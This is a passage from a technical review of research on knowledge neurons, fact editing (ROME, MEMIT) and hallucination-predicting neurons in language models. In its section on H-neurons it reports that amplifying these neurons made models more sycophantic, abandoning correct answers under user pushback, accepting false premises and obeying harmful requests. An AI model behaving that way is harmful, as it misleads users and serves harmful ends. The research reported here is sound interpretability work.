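| Facts | Neurons zeroed | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one phrasing | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
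| Inconsistent | Those for one phrasing | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all phrasings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For the inconsistent facts, zeroing the neurons found for one phrasing worked 34% of the time on that phrasing and 4% of the time on the others. If the search had picked the wrong neurons, the edit should have failed on the original phrasing too, so search errors can't fully explain the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, which they call "query localization".

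Zeroing the neurons for all phrasings raised generality to 40%, but it also doubled perplexity on ordinary text and changed half of the unrelated answers. Some of that 40% probably comes from general damage to the model rather than removal of the fact.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why different phrasings activate different neurons. They weakened the strongest attention scores for a prompt, which reduced the activations of the neurons found for that prompt and made the right answer less likely. The activations of neurons found for other phrasings hardly changed. When the wording changes, attention passes a different input to the MLP layers, which can activate different neurons.

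### Reversals and synonyms

These edits may be unreliable only because changing a few neurons is a weak intervention. ROME is a much stronger method that rewrites an entire weight matrix in an MLP layer, and it relies on a similar idea of where facts are stored. Niu and colleagues tested whether facts changed by ROME stay changed when the question takes a different form.

For the synonym test, they edited a person's field of work and then asked for the person's occupation. For the symmetry test, they edited one direction of the link between a country and its capital, then asked about the other. An edit passed if the new answer became more likely than the old one. Niu and colleagues report these scores, based on 568 facts about fields of work and 937 about capitals:

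| Edit | Follow-up | GPT-2 XL: edit works | GPT-2 XL: follow-up passes | Llama-2-7B: edit works | Llama-2-7B: follow-up passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaxagoras works in the field of *linguistics* | Anaxagoras is a famous *linguist* | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |
| Ottawa is the capital of *Italy* | The capital of Italy is *Ottawa* | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| The capital of Canada is *Rome* | Rome is the capital of *Canada* | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |

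The poor symmetry results are compatible with fact storage. In a lookup table, an entry that responds to "Canada" and returns "Rome" would not necessarily respond to a prompt that mentions Rome but not Canada. The model could store the fact separately in each direction, in which case ROME changed only one entry. Niu and colleagues would reply that a one-way association isn't knowledge, and they call what the MLP weights store "token expression patterns". That part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. Under either description, anyone who asks the edited model the question in reverse will usually get the old answer.

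The synonym results are harder to dismiss. "Anaxagoras" appears in both prompts, so editing an entry that stored what he worked on should have changed the model's answer to both, but about half of the edits failed. Niu and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

These tests show that ROME edits can succeed on their own prompts almost every time without changing the facts more generally. They didn't cover knowledge neurons, so they don't show what would happen after a successful neuron edit.

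### Routing instead of storage

The neurons may instead adjust answers that come from other parts of the model. Balogh (2026) argues this in *Darkness Visible* about the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters). Balogh assigns 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons roles in "routing", meaning that they strengthen or weaken predictions already in the residual stream. Five of them, for example, push the prediction toward common words such as "the" and "and".

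Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons in that layer for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of these 20 were among the 27 routing neurons, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank highly for a prompt about Jupiter or the chemical symbol for gold.

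Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have lowered it if the neurons stored the answers. The probability rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one. Balogh's explanation is that the neurons push toward common words, so removing them makes the answer that attention has supplied more likely.

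Balogh also tried to move facts by patching, copying the top 20 activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. In the five pairs of countries tested, this never made the model output the first country's capital. Balogh acknowledges that, with only five pairs, this is just an illustration.

The rise of 8.0 points is surprising, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive attribution score should make the answer less likely. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, which would include neurons that make the answer less likely. In that case, the result wouldn't conflict with that of Dai and colleagues, who kept only neurons with large positive scores. The neurons may also have a different effect when removed together than when removed one at a time.

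The findings may not carry over to the neurons that Dai and colleagues found. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and all of the evidence comes from the last layer of one small model. Balogh found no similar group of routing neurons in the other 11 layers. General adjustments are also most likely in the last layer, because the earlier layers have already done most of the computation.

The strongest reason for caution is that in GPT-2 Small the same few knowledge neurons turned up nearly every time, whereas in BERT facts with different relations had almost none in common. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts or route them, because BERT reads the text on both sides of the blank and so processes information very differently from GPT-2.

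### From influence to storage to a new fact

The case for editing knowledge neurons depends on inferring that a neuron stores a fact because it influences the answer, and that rewriting the neuron therefore rewrites the fact.

There is good evidence that neurons with high attribution influence factual answers in BERT, though the effect is often too small to change the top answer. The evidence is weaker in other models. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest attribution influenced the answer in the wrong direction.

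The step from influence to storage fails because neurons that do very different things can have the same influence. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of Turkey is" with "Ankara". Zeroing any of these three imaginary neurons would make "Ankara" less likely:

| Neuron | Fires when | Adds | Links Turkey to Ankara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact neuron | The prompt asks for the capital of Turkey | "Ankara" | Yes |
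| City neuron | The prompt asks for any city | City names in general | No |
| Booster neuron | Earlier layers already favor "Ankara" | More "Ankara" | No |

Researchers can tell the two neurons apart by testing other prompts. The city neuron would also fire on "The capital of Greece is", but the booster neuron would not. The booster neuron would fire on "Atatürk's mausoleum is in the city of", which has the same answer as the original prompt but involves a different fact.

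Dai and colleagues' results count against the city neuron as a general explanation, because facts with the same relation shared only some of their neurons. The results don't rule out the booster neuron. It would pass the filter across phrasings, since every phrasing has the same answer, and it would fire on web sentences where the answer fits the blank. It would most naturally be in the top layers, where Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons.

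Even if a neuron does store a fact, it does not follow that editing the neuron would rewrite the fact. The model may use other neurons when the question is phrased differently, as Chen and colleagues found for most facts in Llama-3-8B. A reversed question may depend on a separate stored entry, as the ROME results suggest. Editing the neuron would then change only one route to the answer.

A successful edit also doesn't show that a neuron stored the fact, because an edit can succeed on a neuron that stores nothing. Someone could rewrite the booster neuron so that it adds "Istanbul" instead of more "Ankara". The model might then name Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, and the edit would pass a reliability test and probably a generality test. But the model would also be likely to say, wrongly, that Atatürk's mausoleum is in Istanbul.

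### What defenders can still say

Facts could still be stored in the MLP layers even if no small set of neurons stores them, since a fact could be spread over the weights of hundreds of neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building MLPs that store facts efficiently, describes the editing studies as strong empirical evidence that MLPs store facts in language models. Successful edits are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because an edit can work through a neuron that stored nothing. But Balogh's results don't refute the claim, since they concern only the last layer, and Balogh accepts earlier evidence that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers.

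Defenders can also point to the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, where activating one neuron was often enough to recover facts about a person the prompt didn't name. Yona and colleagues call these neurons "access points", which is a weaker claim than saying they store the facts. A neuron can help the model retrieve Obama's birthplace or his wife's name without storing either.

Some uses of the search require only that the neurons it finds influence the model's output. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find neurons associated with a model's knowledge about social bias, and strengthens them to make its answers less biased. If this has the intended effect and few others, it doesn't matter whether the neurons store that knowledge. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025)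 extended the idea to MiniGPT-4, a model that describes images. When they added noise to the neurons they found for "bear", the model described a photograph of a bear on a rocky ledge as a large, dark-haired man. They also call these knowledge neurons, although recognizing a bear in a photograph is quite different from recalling a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

Chen and colleagues themselves want to keep neurons as the unit of study, because they are easy to test and change. They propose choosing neurons by how high and how steady their scores are across phrasings. With $\mu$ for a neuron's average score over the phrasings, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for two adjustable weights, they rank neurons by

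$$\beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

For inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, zeroing the neurons chosen this way raised generality from 4% to 30%, while locality stayed at 88% and perplexity rose by only 9%. So even these facts have some neurons that matter for several phrasings, and an editor can find them. But reliability was only 34%, so about two thirds of the erasures failed even on the original prompt.

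## Are the neurons a search finds the only ones that matter?

An edit that removes an output is complete only if no other neurons can produce the same output. Most attempts to erase facts from Llama-3-8B failed, likely in part because the search missed some of the neurons involved. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a fact is usually spread over many neurons supports this explanation.

### Neurons that predict false answers

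Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning that they state something false as if it were true. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict this in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. At each token, they measured how large a neuron's contribution was compared with the output of its whole layer:

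$$\text{CETT} = \frac{\lVert a\,w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert \text{layer output} \rVert}$$

They averaged this score over the tokens of the answer (such as a name) and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a sparse probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

The H-neurons made up at most 0.035% of a model's neurons, and only 0.002%, or about nine neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B. On new trivia questions, probes using these neurons identified false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for equally many random neurons. Guessing would give 50%, so even random neurons contain some of the signal, which hints that the H-neurons aren't the only ones involved.

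Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful requests. The trend wasn't smooth in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that simply suppressing or amplifying them isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

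In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The probes worked again. On biomedical questions, the Gemma probe used eight neurons and had an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would give 0.5.

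They also checked whether the neurons the search found were the only ones that could do this. For each chosen neuron, they looked for others whose scores had a correlation above 0.7 with its own. They repeated the search on resampled data and compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They also replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, and checked how many of the original neurons still ranked at the top.

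| Questions (Gemma 3 4B) | Neurons chosen | With a correlated partner | Similarity of repeated searches | Still at the top with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons had a correlated partner outside the set. Two sets of ten neurons share about six if their similarity is 0.45 and about eight if it is 0.69.

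### Why an L1 probe picks arbitrarily

An L1 probe tends to pick one neuron from a group of similar ones, and small accidents of the data decide which. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the probe predicts best when their two weights add up to 2. It could divide the weight in any of these ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
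| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three options give identical predictions and the same L1 penalty, so training does not favor any of them. But real neurons are rarely exact copies. If B's activation is 1% larger than A's throughout the training questions, a weight of 1.98 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the L1 penalty is smallest with all the weight on B. In another sample of questions, A might be slightly larger, and the weight would go to A instead. An L2 penalty favors splitting the weight between similar neurons, so a large disagreement between probes trained with the two penalties suggests that the L1 probe selected from a group of near-duplicates.

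Which neuron the probe picks makes no difference for prediction, but it could matter a great deal for editing, because B might keep promoting false answers after an editor silences A. Correlation alone doesn't show that B would do this. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, and neurons that fire on the same answers can have very different output vectors. Cavus and colleagues suggest intervening on the correlated partners, but leave that for future work.

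Cavus and colleagues' own interventions had small effects. Setting nine H-neurons to zero in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and setting seven to zero in MedGemma lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues count them as evidence that the neurons affect behavior. But suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, more than half the drop from suppressing H-neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy to 50.4%, a change twice as large as the drop from suppressing H-neurons. These results are weak evidence that H-neurons affect accuracy differently from other neurons in the same layers.

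The direction is also surprising, since one might expect a model to answer more accurately with its hallucination neurons suppressed. This may be partly because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If suppression made the models less compliant, they may have refused to answer some questions they would otherwise have guessed correctly.

Two entirely different sets of neurons can detect the same false answers. The clearest sign of this comes from testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. In Gemma, the neurons chosen for web searches and those chosen for biomedical questions did not overlap, yet the probe trained on web searches had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions.

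Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they retrained each probe with different random seeds, the average similarity between the chosen sets of neurons was 0.467. Their probes transferred much less well than Cavus and colleagues' did, with an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their six areas included classifying the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong label. The probes may have transferred poorly because these tasks involve different kinds of mistakes, whereas Cavus and colleagues' datasets all ask for facts.

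### Every subset of twelve neurons

Testing every combination of neurons shows more directly how many an effect requires. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, testing all $2^{12}$, or 4,096, subsets of each group. The idea came from an example in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know whether such an effect needs the whole group and whether other neurons could produce it.

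In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for the capital of a country. Yavuz picked 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the margin, the amount by which the right option's logit exceeded the wrong one's. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the 12 picked neurons also had nearly the same effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

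However, replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. The model depended on this steady signal, which apparently carried no information about any particular country. This is a real example of the problem with zero ablation described earlier, and a comparison with random neurons didn't reveal it. Someone using zero ablation to find neurons for editing one capital would have chosen neurons that affect all of them.

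The second study used questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model presumably has to identify Simba first. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. This usually made the intermediate answer, "Simba", more likely than the final one, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

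| Model | Answer flips with all 12 | Smallest subset that flips it (median and range) | Non-overlapping subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 questions | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 questions | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough to flip the answer, and in 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. These counts are minimums, since Yavuz tested only combinations of the 12 selected neurons and there may be others outside that group. But Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the logits and didn't check what text the model would write with them. The models are also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and each was tested on at most 11 questions.

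Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically cut the margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying a new one.

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data. The same pattern would appear if patching any of the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons could flip the answer, and 12 neurons contain two separate sets of five. With a margin of 4, it would take nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. So two separate subsets that each flip an answer don't necessarily belong to two separate mechanisms.

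### Removing one set while another remains

Yavuz's second study mostly concerned pushing a model toward a different answer. Researchers studying knowledge neurons have instead asked whether a model can still give an answer without some of the neurons linked to it. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) proposed that two sets of neurons can hold the same fact, so a model needs only one set to be active. It called these "degenerate" knowledge neurons, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job.

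*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For facts in GPT-2 with two such sets, suppressing one set lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 7.9% of its original value, and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. Two independent drops of 7.9% would combine to only about 15%, so each set mattered much more when the other was suppressed.

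Removing one of two sets of neurons can have a much smaller effect than removing both, even if neither set takes over from the other. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and each set adds 2 to the right answer's logit margin. With both sets active, the margin is 4 and the right answer has a probability of 98%. Removing one set lowers the probability to 88%, a relative drop of 10%, while removing both lowers it to 50%, a relative drop of 49%. Each set contributes the same amount to the margin throughout, and the difference comes entirely from the shape of the softmax function. An editor who tested only one set would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

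### Self-repair

Removing one part of a model sometimes changes what the other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When the missing layer was near the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the top answer had lost. At that rate, removing a layer that had added 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6, so ablation would show less than a third of the layer's contribution.

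Some of the compensation came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less once that answer was weaker. *The Hydra Effect* studied whole layers, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect on ordinary text after removing a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each attention layer. The compensation was noisy and incomplete, and some of it came from a small number of MLP neurons that cancel the output of earlier parts of the model.

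Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate when something breaks behave the same way all the time, although the name "self-repair" suggests a mechanism that switches on only then. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with their activations from a statement with the opposite verdict removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

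They then varied the strength of this signal, $\lambda$, in steps. At 1 the main neurons are normal, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have their values from the opposite statement. If a mechanism switched on when the signal failed, the contributions of later parts should have jumped at some point. Instead, most of them changed along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

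Here $E$ is a later part's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the portion of $E$ that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the part responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, including neurons and pieces of attention heads. Of these, 68 clearly responded, and 52 of the 68 had a negative $\gamma$. They call these 52 "counterweights". One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin of the right verdict by 2.1 in normal use but raised it by 3.9 when the main neurons' signal was strongly reversed.

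A negative $\gamma$ can have very different consequences for an edit. Suppose a main neuron adds 2 to an answer's margin, and one later neuron has a $\gamma$ of −1.4:

| Later neuron | Its normal contribution | Its contribution without the main neuron | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight (own = 0) | −1.4 | 0 | Falls from 0.6 to 0 |
| Dormant backup (own = 1.4) | 0 | 1.4 | Falls from 2 to 1.4 |

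Removing the main neuron lowers the margin by 0.6 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by that test. The deletion is complete with a pure counterweight, because nothing is left to support the answer, but with a dormant backup the model still gives the same answer with most of its original margin.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied apparent backups in GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the person who receives an object, a task like the one used to test RelP. Three attention heads are known to supply the name, but removing them only lowered the right name's margin from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also removed eight known backup heads, the total damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

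They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of that part in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. So no attribution method that relies only on these measurements can be sure of finding all the neurons behind an answer. They instead measure how much each candidate's importance grows once the known parts are removed. This ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

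Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, of which GPT-2 Small has 144. Their method needs two runs per candidate, so checking every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 917,000 runs for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues present evidence on single neurons, but only for true-or-false verdicts at one token. It is still unclear how often neurons act as backups when a model recalls a fact in ordinary text.

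### Deletion and insertion

An edit can delete the old answer's support or insert support for a new answer, and redundancy makes deletion much harder. Let $m$ be the old answer's margin over the new one, and let $c_i$ be neuron $i$'s contribution to that margin. If later layers restore a share $r$ of whatever the edit removes, zeroing a set of neurons $S$ changes the answer only if

$$(1 - r)\sum_{i \in S} c_i > m$$

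To insert the new answer through a single neuron, an editor needs that neuron to add some amount $d$ to the new answer's logit, with

$$d > m$$

Suppose the margin is 3 and many neurons contribute 0.5 each. Without self-repair, the editor has to zero seven of them. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, as they do in the middle of Chinchilla, the editor has to zero 21. But the editor could instead change the output vector of just one of these neurons. If its activation on the prompt is 2 and its new output vector adds 1.6 to the new answer's logit per unit of activation, it adds 3.2 in total, which is enough.

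Zeroing a neuron can remove only what that neuron contributes, which limits deletion. Insertion has no such limit because an editor can make the output vector longer, though this also increases the side effects wherever else the neuron fires. Later layers may counteract an insertion too, but a longer vector can overcome that. By this definition, multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 was partly an insertion.

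Patching a neuron deletes its old contribution and inserts a new one at the same time. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves for a simplified model that patching and ablation measure different quantities, and that neither limits the other. Suppose each of two neurons adds 1 to the margin of "Ankara" over "Athens" on a prompt about Turkey and subtracts 2 on a prompt about Greece, while the rest of the model adds 0.5 on both. On the Turkey prompt:

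| Change | Margin of "Ankara" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 | Ankara |
| Zero one neuron | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Ankara |
| Zero both neurons | 0.5 | Ankara |
| Patch one neuron from the Greece prompt | 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5 | Athens |

Patching either neuron makes it look decisive, while zeroing either makes it look unnecessary. This example involves no self-repair at all.

Redundancy also affects which neurons a search finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with logic gates. If an output needs either A or B (an OR gate), breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one in a broken model brings the output back. If it needs both (an AND gate), breaking either one stops the output, and restoring only one doesn't help. So deleting an output is difficult only when neurons are alternatives to each other, because removing any one of several successive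 steps in a computation is enough to stop it.

A search that removes parts one by one can miss some that matter. Suppose two parts, A and B, form an OR gate, so either one is enough to produce the output. Removing A changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant. With A still removed, removing B makes the output disappear, so B looks like the only part that matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar error for AND gates, where both parts are needed but a search that restores parts one by one can find only one of them.

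A second set of parts that can produce the answer by itself may not act as a backup when the first is removed. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections between layers and attention heads that could do the naming task alone. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each had 100% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. But removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though most of the other set remained. This result isn't typical, because the search favored sets whose removal breaks the task.

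For each of the 11 questions put to Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz chose one group of 12 neurons to set to zero and another to patch. In three cases, patching made the model give the intermediate answer, but zeroing did not change its correct answer. For example, when asked for the native language of the composer of the Ninth Symphony, the model said "Beethoven" after patching but still said "German" after zeroing. In only one case did zeroing change the correct answer while patching failed to produce the intermediate one.

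A successful insertion therefore gives little evidence about whether a search found all the neurons behind the old answer. Arora and colleagues' completeness test is more informative because it tests deletion. The neurons they found for verb agreement passed this test, so a search can find a nearly complete set, at least for a narrow grammatical choice.

Suppressing a behavior such as hallucination is harder than replacing one fact, because there is no single new answer to insert. Doing it by silencing neurons requires finding all the neurons that contribute to the behavior. An L1 probe is poorly suited to this because its penalty removes near-duplicates from the list. Gao and colleagues note that too strong a penalty would leave out neurons that contribute to hallucination, while too weak a penalty would include neurons the model needs for ordinary language. Silencing a more complete set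 could therefore do more damage to the model's other abilities.

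## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the place where a model stores a fact is the place to change it. The case for editing a located neuron depends on this assumption, but researchers have tested it mostly on whole MLP layers, because the best-known methods for locating facts (causal tracing) and editing them (ROME) both work on layers.

### Causal tracing

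Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both methods. Causal tracing is a form of patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the software saves the residual stream at every layer and token.
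2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the software adds the same noise but puts back the clean residual stream at one layer and one token. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect of that layer and token is the probability they recover:

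$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 92% in the clean run and nearly zero with noise. If restoring one state raises it to 40%, that state is enough to recover over two fifths of the lost probability, but this doesn't show that the model needs the state to produce the answer.

When Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Researchers usually restore five or ten adjacent MLP layers together, which makes the location less precise.

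Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### How ROME rewrites a layer

ROME treats an MLP layer as a lookup table whose keys and values belong to the whole layer, not to single neurons. Changing the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps.

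The key, $k_*$, is the list of all the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle". ROME averages these activations over about 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that the key depends less on context.

The value, $v_*$, is a new output for the layer at that token. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt. A second term in the optimization keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

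Finally, ROME changes the matrix $W$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Of all the updates that achieve this, ROME uses the one that changes the layer's outputs least on the Wikipedia sample. The update is called "rank-one" because it is the product of a single column and a single row.

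Write $u$ for $C^{-1}k_*$. The formula then adds $u_i\Lambda$ to the output vector of neuron $i$, so every neuron gets the same vector, scaled by its own number $u_i$. Take an imaginary layer of three neurons that fire independently of one another, in which case $u_i$ is the neuron's activation on the subject divided by its average squared activation on ordinary text:

| Neuron | Activation on "Space Needle" | Average squared activation | $u_i$ | Share of the new output it supplies |
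|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 9% |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |

ROME changes neuron B's output vector the most because B is usually quiet but fires on the Space Needle. It also changes those of A and C, since a neuron's output vector stays the same only if its $u_i$ is exactly zero. In a real layer, the neurons' activations are correlated, so even the output vector of a neuron that is silent on the subject will usually change. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and ROME alters the output vectors of nearly all of them. Its success is therefore no evidence that any single neuron stored the fact.

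Editing succeeds, at least on the usual tests. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Niu and colleagues later found that many edits fail on reversed questions and synonyms.

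Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject, around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were largest. They took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts. But both peaks come from averages over many facts, and they can coincide even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

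MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME by calculating the changes for many facts together and spreading them over several MLP layers. It can handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the layers where tracing locates individual facts with the layers that MEMIT edits. They used the 28-layer model GPT-J and 652 facts that it could already complete correctly. MEMIT normally edits GPT-J's early-to-middle layers, but for many of these facts the tracing effect was largest elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

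They edited each fact separately at eight layers spread through the model and at layer 6, ROME's default. Their main measure of success was how far the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

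Hase and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted an edit's success from the layer edited, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success. The layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure is partly an artifact. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, where it can hardly work. It makes its change at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves very little for tracing to explain. Success on rephrased prompts is a fairer test because the layer explains only 27.9% of the variation. Tracing added just 2.4 percentage points there, so the conclusion still holds.

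Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing is a better guide to other kinds of edit. They tried five editing problems, using the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain as an example. For each problem they used ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary further training with a limit on how far each weight could move, applied to either one layer or five.

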